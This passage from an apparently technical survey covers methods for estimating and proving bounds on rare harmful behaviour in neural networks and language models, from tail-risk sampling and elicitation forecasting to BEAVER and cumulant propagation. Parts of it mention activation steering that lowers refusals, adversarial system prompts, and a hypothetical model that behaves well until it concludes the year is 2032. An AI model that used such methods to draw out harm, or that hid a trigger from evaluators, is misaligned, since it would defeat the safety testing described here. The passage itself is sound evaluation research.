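The same ideas apply when the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

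A language model judged the replies, and tests this large are sensitive to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if none were harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes fewer mistakes than that, but its errors may still account for part of the increase.

To avoid drawing 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model as q. They make the copy by adding a vector to the model's activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few replies can get enormous weights. To prevent this, they blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to produce matching estimates.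 The comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates.

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the highest estimate among 25 ordinary paraphrases was 0.0015.

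### Forecasting from smaller samples

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst query is to produce unwanted behaviour, among far more queries than anyone can test. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. In many datasets, the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. The method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

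Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method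 that fits a curve to all the queries. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues replace that shortcut with their estimates for harmful replies in general. If a share s of queries has an elicitation probability above some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is 1%, that is 63% for 100 queries. Their predictions were accurate on held-out queries, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random. Nearly every held-out query was therefore a rewording of a request already in the evaluation set.

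Both methods assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, and updating the forecasts during deployment. That may work for ordinary users, but attackers can change their queries in response to what the model does.

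## Proving bounds on the probabilities

A confidence interval always leaves some chance that the true probability lies outside it. Removing that chance requires a proof that covers every possible input. Most of the methods below divide the possibilities into regions and prove, for as many regions as they can, that the behaviour always or never occurs there. They leave the probability of the remaining regions out of the lower bound and include it in the upper bound.

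### Cutting the toy model into boxes

We can bound the toy model's approval rate by dividing the unit square into four equal boxes. The model approves everyone in the top right box, where both features are at least 0.5, and rejects everyone in the bottom left box, where both are below 0.5. The other two boxes contain some approvals and some rejections. Each box has probability 0.25, so the approval rate must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. A 4 by 4 grid has six boxes where the model always approves, six where it always rejects and four with both outcomes, which narrows the range to 0.375–0.625.

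The verdict on a box doesn't depend on the input distribution D. If x₂ runs only from 0 to 0.5, as in the first section, the same 16 verdicts still apply and only the boxes' probabilities change. The range becomes 0.125–0.375, and the true rate is 0.25.

An n by n grid leaves a gap of 1/n between the limits, so a gap below 0.01 takes over 10,000 equal boxes. Splitting only the undecided boxes takes far fewer. Seven rounds of quartering them give a gap of 1/128 after examining 509 boxes, compared with 16,384 for a full grid with the same gap.

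### Branch and bound

Boetius and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks with a method called branch and bound:

1. Start with one box that contains all inputs, and with limits of 0 and 1 on the probability.
2. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
3. Compute a range that is sure to contain the network's output everywhere in each box.
4. If the whole range has the property in question, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If none of it does, subtract the box's probability from the upper limit.
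5. Otherwise, split the box in two and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the difficult one. The simplest approach, interval arithmetic, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. Suppose one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output adds the two (leaving out ReLU). The output is always 2x₁, so on the unit square it lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives ranges of 0 to 2 and −1 to 1 for the neurons, then adds them to get −1 to 3 for the output, because it doesn't track that both neurons use the same x₂. On a smaller box, with x₁ from 0.5 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0 to 0.25, it gives 0.75 to 1.75, while the true range is 1 to 1.5. Splitting helps because the overshoot shrinks with the box. Boetius and colleagues use a tighter method called CROWN, which carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network, so x₂ cancels in this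 example.

The method is sound, meaning its limits are always correct. It counts a box only when the range shows that all the inputs inside satisfy the condition or that none do. The boxes don't overlap, and the probability of the undecided ones stays in the gap between the limits. A user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid limits.

The algorithm is also complete, meaning that it eventually answers any yes/no question about the probabilities, under three conditions. The first is that the true value must not equal the threshold exactly. The toy model approves exactly half of applicants, so if someone asks whether it approves at least half, the bounds approach 0.5 from both sides without ever settling the question. Changing the threshold by a tiny amount avoids this. The second condition is that the probability of an output falling exactly on the decision boundary must be zero,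 and the third is that the algorithm must eventually split every feature. The splitting rule that Boetius and colleagues found fastest doesn't meet the third condition, but a variant that regularly splits a box's longest side does, and is about as fast.

Bounding a conditional probability or a ratio takes one more step, which is to combine the limits on the two probabilities being divided. Take the earlier fairness example, with approval rates of 45% and 60%. If the proved limits are 44–46% and 59–61%, the ratio lies between 0.44/0.61 = 0.72 and 0.46/0.59 = 0.78. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.8, so the model certainly fails the test and the limits don't need to be narrower.

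### How fast branch and bound is

Boetius and colleagues compared their tool with FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, on very small networks with two or three inputs. On the problems that both tools solved, their tool took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44. Their tool also solved four more problems within the 15-minute limit. On robustness questions about ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for crewless aircraft, it took 21 seconds on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, had needed 33 minutes on better hardware, though not for exactly the same inputs.

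A third test asked how often three ACAS Xu networks break a safety rule when all inputs are equally likely:

| Network | Limits after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate | Time for the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

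The exact rates come from an older tool, ProVe_SLR. The sampling method ε-ProVe took 20 to 65 seconds to produce upper limits of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%, which hold with 99.9% confidence. For two of the three networks, branch and bound had a tighter upper limit after 10 seconds, and that limit holds with certainty.

Plain sampling would still be more precise. For the first network, 100,000 random inputs would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.36% to 1.50%, and a network this small can process them in seconds. An hour of proving leaves a range four times as wide. Proving takes this long even for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, so it is worthwhile only if the user values certainty.

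The number of inputs matters most. With ten features and a boundary like the toy model's, a gap of around 0.01 would require on the order of 10¹⁸ undecided boxes. Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark from US census data, in which networks predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and the tool checks demographic parity between the sexes. The tool handled up to seven features in under 30 minutes but reached the one-hour time limit at eight. Adding neurons, even up to 10,000 in one layer, made little difference, but the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

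The proof still depends on two assumptions. The tool needs a formula for the probability of any box, so D has to be something like a set of independent features or a Bayesian network (a graph of conditional probabilities). The census benchmark uses a Bayesian network fitted to data, so the proof applies to that fitted distribution, not the US population. The tool also ignores rounding errors in its arithmetic.

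### Splitting on neurons

Boxes fit diagonal boundaries badly. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the sign of a ReLU neuron's input. Once the signs of all these inputs are fixed, the network is a linear function. If a network for the toy model had a neuron whose input was x₁ + x₂ − 1, one split on that input's sign would separate all approvals from all rejections.

The hard part is then computing the probability of each region, which is easy for a box but not for a region with many slanted sides. Wang and Tsiotras describe the calculation as easy when the inputs follow a bell curve, but with several constraints at once, even this case has no general closed formula and requires numerical integration. For other distributions, they suggest integration or random sampling, though bounds computed by sampling are no longer certain.

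The method is provably sound and complete for ReLU networks if the region probabilities are exact. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed earlier tools on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs, including classifiers for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

A lender may want to know how the approval rate would change with a different cut-off. The cumulative distribution function (cdf) of the model's score gives the probability that the score is at most y, for every y, so the lender can use it to find the approval rate at any cut-off. In the toy model, the score x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.2 with probability 0.68, so raising the cut-off from 1 to 1.2 would lower the approval rate from 50% to 32%.

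*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the cumulative distribution function (cdf) of a network's output. A ReLU network divides its inputs into flat-sided regions and is linear on each. If the input density is a polynomial on each region, the cdf is a sum of integrals that a computer can evaluate exactly.

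For other activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, the method first draws one chain of straight segments just above the curve and another just below it. Where the curve bends downwards, it uses tangents for the upper chain and chords for the lower one, and where the curve bends upwards, it does the reverse. Replacing every neuron's activation function with these chains yields two ReLU networks, one whose output is never below the original's and one whose output is never above it. Because a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, the method swaps the two chains for negative weights. It also bounds the input density above and below with simpler functions. With more segments and smaller regions, the bounds converge to the true curve.

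Kofnov and colleagues tested the method on small networks for three standard datasets (diabetes, irises and wines), with one to three uncertain inputs. The average gap between the limits ranged from below 0.0001 to 0.076, depending on the dataset and the number of uncertain inputs. They note that estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the limits. In one set of iris tests, this happened at an average of 1,093 of 8,000 points on the curve. These misses should be tiny, because with so many samples the error should almost never exceed 0.0002 anywhere on the curve. An estimate can therefore fall outside the limits only where they are extremely close together or the true value is very near one of them.

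The method works for small networks because they have few regions. A network with three layers of 12 neurons can have on the order of 3 million regions with two inputs and 10³² with ten. The bounds also hold only if every input stays within a fixed range, and normally distributed inputs can fall outside any such range.

### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyses programs by replacing many possible values with one simpler object, such as "positive". In its classical form, the object covers every value that could occur, so the conclusions are certain. The probabilistic version lacks that guarantee, and Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, describe its results as "not safe" and closer to an average case.

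The method pushes a distribution through the network one layer at a time. It groups the possible values, records the total probability of each group, and spreads that probability evenly over the group's members. It then applies the layer and groups the results again. In one example, two inputs each take a whole number from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two neurons both compute their sum followed by ReLU. The groups are "negative", "zero" and "positive". After the layer, both neurons are zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7.

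Those figures are exact because the inputs are spread evenly within each group. On the toy model's 2 by 2 grid, the method would give an approval rate of 0.5. If the applicants in the two mixed boxes all lay above the diagonal, the true rate would be 0.75, but the method would still give 0.5.

Errors can also arise between layers. Zhang and Wiklicky state that one can analyse each layer separately and chain the results, but this is exact only if grouping values between layers loses no information that affects later results. Suppose the first layer turns every input into 4, and the method records only that the output is positive. If the method then spreads the probability evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the next layer subtracts 2.5, it gives a positive result a probability of 0.5, when the true probability is 1.

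They applied the grid version to an MNIST classifier with 887,530 parameters. To make the inputs countable, they divided each image into 16 blocks and made each block entirely black or white, which leaves 65,536 possible images. The network was generally more likely to classify an image as a 3 when its top left corner was bright. These images look little like handwriting, so the result may not hold for real digits.

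*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), a companion paper, replaces the grid with either a smooth curve or a set of clusters. The curve can be a sum of a few bell-shaped bumps. In the worked example, a layer that computes 2x + 1 doubles the curve's width but leaves its height unchanged. If the curve is read as a density, its total probability also doubles, so it would need rescaling. The cluster version uses the centre of each cluster to represent all its members. With a single cluster for the toy model, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), which the model approves, so the estimated approval rate would be 100%.

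Grids, curves and clusters therefore give only approximations, with no bound on their error. They may still be useful for seeing roughly where the probability goes inside a network.

### BEAVER

A language model's possible replies to a fixed prompt form a tree of texts, and LLMChecker explores only part of it. BEAVER, from Wadhwa and colleagues, uses the unexplored part to compute guaranteed bounds on the probabilities.

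Suppose a prompt asks for a private address. The model's reply starts with "No" with probability 0.5 and then ends with probability 0.9, so "No" is the complete reply with probability 0.45. That reply is acceptable, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.45. If BEAVER has also found complete replies that disclose the address, with a total probability of 0.12, the upper limit is 0.88. The remaining 0.43 is the probability of unfinished replies, which might or might not disclose the address.

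At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is complete, a separate program checks it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. To save memory, it discards very unlikely continuations but still counts their probability towards the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid.

BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on model runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method expanding one text per run can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each text separately, and thousands of unlikely texts can add up to a lot of probability, so the gap between the bounds can stay wide even when BEAVER finishes.

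The experiments covered three constraints: don't reveal email addresses from the Enron archive, don't write insecure C or C++ code, and don't produce toxic text. Each had 300 prompts, which combined a request with an adversarial system prompt. A prompt is "risky" if the probability of an acceptable reply is certainly below 0.9, and "safe" if it is certainly at least 0.9. These are the results for toxicity:

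| Model | Average limits on the probability of a non-toxic reply | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68–0.91 | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.03–0.32 | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00–0.39 | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57–0.79 | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02–0.24 | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

The last column is for a method that draws random replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this method while running the model less often. For insecure code the ratio was only 1.2, and BEAVER left nearly half of the prompts undecided.

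The factor of 7.6 overstates BEAVER's practical advantage, because the sampling method also had to produce guaranteed limits. An ordinary confidence interval would need far fewer replies. The budget of 2,500 runs allows about 78 full-length replies, which is plenty to show that a model with a non-toxic rate of 30% is below 90%. BEAVER's advantage is that its answer for a prompt cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

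BEAVER can also test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from two models and bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow each one. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, the final answer was certifiably risky for 22% with one model and 49% with the other, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

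BEAVER takes a manageable two minutes or so per prompt, but replies were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. The bounds don't cover anything harmful that a model would write after that point. The number of texts to explore grows quickly with length. The results also apply only to temperature 1, and BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

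In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute only a lower limit on the probability of harm. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless replies, and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. The steering is not guaranteed to work, but the limit holds regardless, because it is the sum of the probabilities of harmful replies that the search has found. Such a limit can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER on the same budget.

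### Compact proofs

BEAVER treats the model as a black box that outputs probabilities. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead uses an understanding of the model's inner workings to shorten a proof about all its inputs.

The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so with one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets slightly more than half the weight.

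A proof here is an argument plus a computation on the model's weights that together give a lower bound on accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one checks far fewer cases by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simplified sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them.

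Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by replacing parts of the calculation with simpler approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. A trick that the researchers call "mean+diff" makes the resulting bound less pessimistic. Suppose two parts of a model contribute −y and y, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10. Moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the worst cases restores the correct answer.

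| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without mean+diff | 2 million | 34.9% |

Some of the 102 proof strategies gave lower bounds close to zero, which are true but useless. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be higher when the explanation matched the model more closely, but the relationship was loose. In the clearest case, a measure of the match accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

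For four numbers, checking every input is feasible and gives the best result, so these proofs are mainly a trial for larger problems. With ten, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs to check, while the proof that takes 34 million operations for four numbers would grow only with the square of the sequence length.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends also using the trade-off between proof length and tightness to grade explanations. A good explanation of a network should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to networks that learned to combine permutations, and argues from the results that earlier explanations were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a type of layer that the original transformers lacked, and aims for proofs that take about as long as reading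 the layer's weights once.

### The objection from worst-case errors

The main objection to proofs about large networks is that worst-case errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically around 1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a total of 100. Later layers can amplify the error. If each of 30 layers could double it, the error bound would grow by a factor of about a billion, even if the real errors mostly cancelled.

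Gross, Agrawal and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer model. Three matrices that help determine attention were each very close to a simpler matrix. But when the researchers assumed that the three small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a network, in which case understanding the model better wouldn't help.

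One reply is to look for more structure anyway. The mean+diff trick doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation, and there may be other regularities to find. But people have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving them from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe a model's activations using a few active features at a time. This would save labour, but the proof would still have to allow for whatever the crosscoder fails to capture.

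Another reply to the objection is to avoid error terms altogether. BEAVER gives bounds that hold with certainty for a model with 70 billion parameters, because it runs the model instead of approximating its layers. However, each result covers only one prompt and a few dozen tokens. For statements about all inputs to a large model, the objection seems right at present, since none of the proofs above comes close to that scale.

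Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggest, as a third option, estimating the typical effect of the errors rather than the worst case. In the example above, that would mean allowing for about 1 instead of 100, but the result would no longer be certain.

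## Estimating from a network's structure without proof

A heuristic estimate allows for the typical effect of whatever an explanation leaves out, rather than the worst case. Take the 10,000 small effects from the end of the previous section. Suppose the correct answer's score leads by 3 and the total of these effects follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that they overturn the answer is about 0.13%. A proof that ignored the signs of the effects would need a lead of more than 100 to rule this out.

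A heuristic account of the transformers that output the largest of four numbers would work in the same way, keeping the explanation that shortened the proofs. When the largest number exceeds the other three by 2 instead of 1, its share of the attention rises from 53% to 79%, which gives the right answer a bigger lead. For each size of gap, the account would treat whatever the explanation leaves out as random noise, calculate its variance from the weights and estimate how often the noise exceeds the lead. This gives a list of conditions with probabilities, which the law of total probability combines into an overall accuracy. But training shaped the leftover effects, so the estimate would be wrong if they cancel more than chance would suggest or all point the same way on some inputs.

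### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal definition of a quantity and an argument about it, and returns a best guess. The quantity might be a network's average output under a given input distribution. The argument describes structure but doesn't have to be a proof. With no argument, the estimator uses defaults such as the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues proposed both heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper.

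For example, suppose we want to estimate the variance of ReLU(Z) + ReLU(−Z), where Z follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Each part has a variance of 0.34. Without an argument, the estimator treats the parts as independent and returns 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. Suppose it is then given the argument that one part is always zero when the other is positive. Their product is therefore always zero, and since each has a mean of 0.40, their covariance is 0 − 0.40 × 0.40 = −0.16. The estimate becomes 0.68 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36. This is correct, because the sum is the absolute value of Z, which has a variance of 0.36. A proof that used only the two variances could show only that the answer lies between 0 and 1.36.

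ARC uses another example to contrast these estimators with sampling. Suppose a function takes n bits as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, because it treats the tested inputs as representative. A structural estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20. It includes the 100 known outputs and keeps the default of 0 for the rest, because it has no argument linking them to the tested inputs.

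In most practical cases, sampling would give the better answer here. If the function only outputs 0 or 1 and the 100 inputs were random, then with 95% confidence it outputs 1 on at least 97% of inputs. ARC holds that if the function really does always output 1, a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation. This strict rule is useful because it prevents good behaviour in tests from lowering the estimated risk by itself. A model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032 could pass any number of ordinary tests, so an estimator has to consider what produces the good behaviour.

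### Cumulant propagation

The most developed heuristic method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which passes a summary of the input distribution through the network one layer at a time. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The general definition writes the average of a product as a sum over all ways to split its factors into groups, with one cumulant for each group. For two factors, this gives

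E[XY] = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X) is the mean of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows:

1. **Inputs.** Write down the cumulants of the input distribution. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
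2. **Linear step.** Combine the cumulants using the layer's weights. If two neurons compute 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁, their variances are 5 and 1 and their covariance is 2. This step adds no error.
3. **Activation function.** Approximate the cumulants after ReLU from those before it.
4. **Output.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then return the estimated mean of the output.

Step 3 uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials chosen to suit a bell curve. For a standard normal input, the expansion of ReLU begins

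ReLU(z) = 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) − …

Stopping after any term gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. Now take two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ that jointly follow a bell curve. The expansion gives the covariance of their ReLU outputs:

Cov = 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

In the earlier example, Z and −Z have a correlation of −1. Using more terms of this series to estimate the covariance changes the estimated variance of the sum:

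| Terms used | Estimated variance of ReLU(Z) + ReLU(−Z) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| ρ | 0.18 |
| ρ and ρ² | 0.34 |
| ρ, ρ² and ρ⁴ | 0.35 |
| All | 0.36 |

With such a strong correlation, a single term overcorrects badly. But in a wide random network, the correlation between two neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. At width 256 that is about 0.06, which makes the first three terms roughly 0.016, 0.0003 and 0.0000001. The first term alone is therefore nearly enough.

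However, a neuron always has a correlation of 1 with itself, so using only the first term would give ReLU(Z) a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34 at any network width. Wu and colleagues fix this by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K is odd, they also track one extra total from the next order (for K = 1, the sum of all the variances). When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

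Higher cumulants matter because ReLU's output is lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.33. If a neuron in the next layer adds 256 such independent values and divides the total by 16, the variance is still 0.34 but the third cumulant falls to 0.02. Wide layers therefore repeatedly bring the distribution closer to a bell curve, and low-order cumulants can capture most of the remaining difference. The amount of computation rises quickly with K, because a layer of width 256 has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances and about 17 million third-order cumulants (counting repeats). For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form that speeds up the calculation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

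### Faster than sampling on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that this method can beat sampling. To estimate an average output with a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations, for a total of n²/ε². Their algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations, which is fewer by a factor of n. The conditions are:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n.
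- The inputs are independent and standard normal.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The error target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The guarantee is for the average error over random draws of the weights, so the algorithm could do badly on an unusual network. But the algorithm uses the weights of the particular network it is given, whereas much of the theory of random networks is about averages over all possible weights. The theorem doesn't formally cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof can be extended to it.

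These networks are untrained and their inputs don't resemble text or photographs, so the result is far from a description of a useful model. But it shows that running a network isn't always the most efficient way to find its average output.

The experiments used ReLU networks and established the correct answers with about 17 billion random inputs per network. At width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The four-layer advantage held across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget and sometimes exceeded a factor of 100. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4.

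The comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that a better implementation could avoid. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing. They compared the K = 3 method with sampling on a similar budget, which allowed 5,695 runs. For probabilities of about 2 in a million, the method's typical error was under 30% of the true value. Sampling's typical error would be around 1,000%, worse than always answering zero. The method was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

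This may not carry over to trained models. Activation extrapolation, a related approach described in the section on sampling, generally did worse than importance sampling on small language models.

The estimates are also differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect them. A developer could therefore train a network to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event that never occurs in the training samples. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising an estimate of the difference between them. This "mechanistic distillation" worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training starts.

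### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is the method's main weakness, even on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If the constant stayed the same, raising K by 1 could reduce the error by a factor of about 64 with 4 layers of width 256, but only about 8 with 32 layers of that width.

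ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 to find better methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of operations. According to AIcrowd, lower scores are better, and the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.5 if that share is smaller.

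Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and sampling did well. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of it. The most detailed overview comes from a contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, who used a language model to help digest the other contestants' write-ups. These are scores from the public test networks:

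| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Improved cumulant propagation | 16.5 |
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 |
| Evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a structural correction | 0.9 |
| Bell-curve approximation given the true means and covariances at every layer | 0.55 |

The "evenly spread inputs" entry comes from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. The average effect of an input's length is known, so only its direction needs testing. The entry runs the network on a fixed set of directions that cover the sphere much more evenly than random ones.

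The improved version of cumulant propagation cut the error of the standard K = 3 method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The last row of the table comes from an experiment that supplied information no contestant had, so it isn't a real entry. It suggests that tracking only means and covariances, however accurately, would bring little further gain at this depth.

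Still, structural information helped the samplers. The entry with a score of 0.9 corrected its sampled averages using a cumulant-based calculation for the first nine layers, which reduced its error by 17.6%. jamesrahenry also reports another contestant's proof that the fixed inputs are almost as good as possible. For random networks of this depth and unlimited width, no other fixed set of the same number of positively weighted inputs could reduce a standard measure of error by more than 0.03%. Further progress probably has to come from reducing the computation needed or from using the weights of the particular network.

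Phase 2 used 16 layers of width 1,024, bringing L/n back down to 1/64, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined 75% of a covariance-based estimate with 25% of a sampled one and reported an error 24.85% below its baseline. If the two errors were unrelated and the covariance-based estimate had a third of the sampled one's mean squared error, the mixture's error would be 25% below that of the covariance-based estimate, which is close to the reported figure. The final rankings depend on a private test with new networks, so they may differ from the public scores for either phase.

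These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only for networks that are wide enough for their depth. But they count against ARC's stronger expectation that the best algorithms for this problem would avoid sampling entirely. For now, a mixture seems better for deep networks.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's long-term aim is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does, for every network, including trained ones. It calls the conjecture that this is possible the matching sampling principle. The average is over random inputs x to a model M, for a given context c. In the toy approval model, c could be the applicant's first score and x the second, with an output of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of approval given the first score, so the principle applies directly to conditional descriptions.

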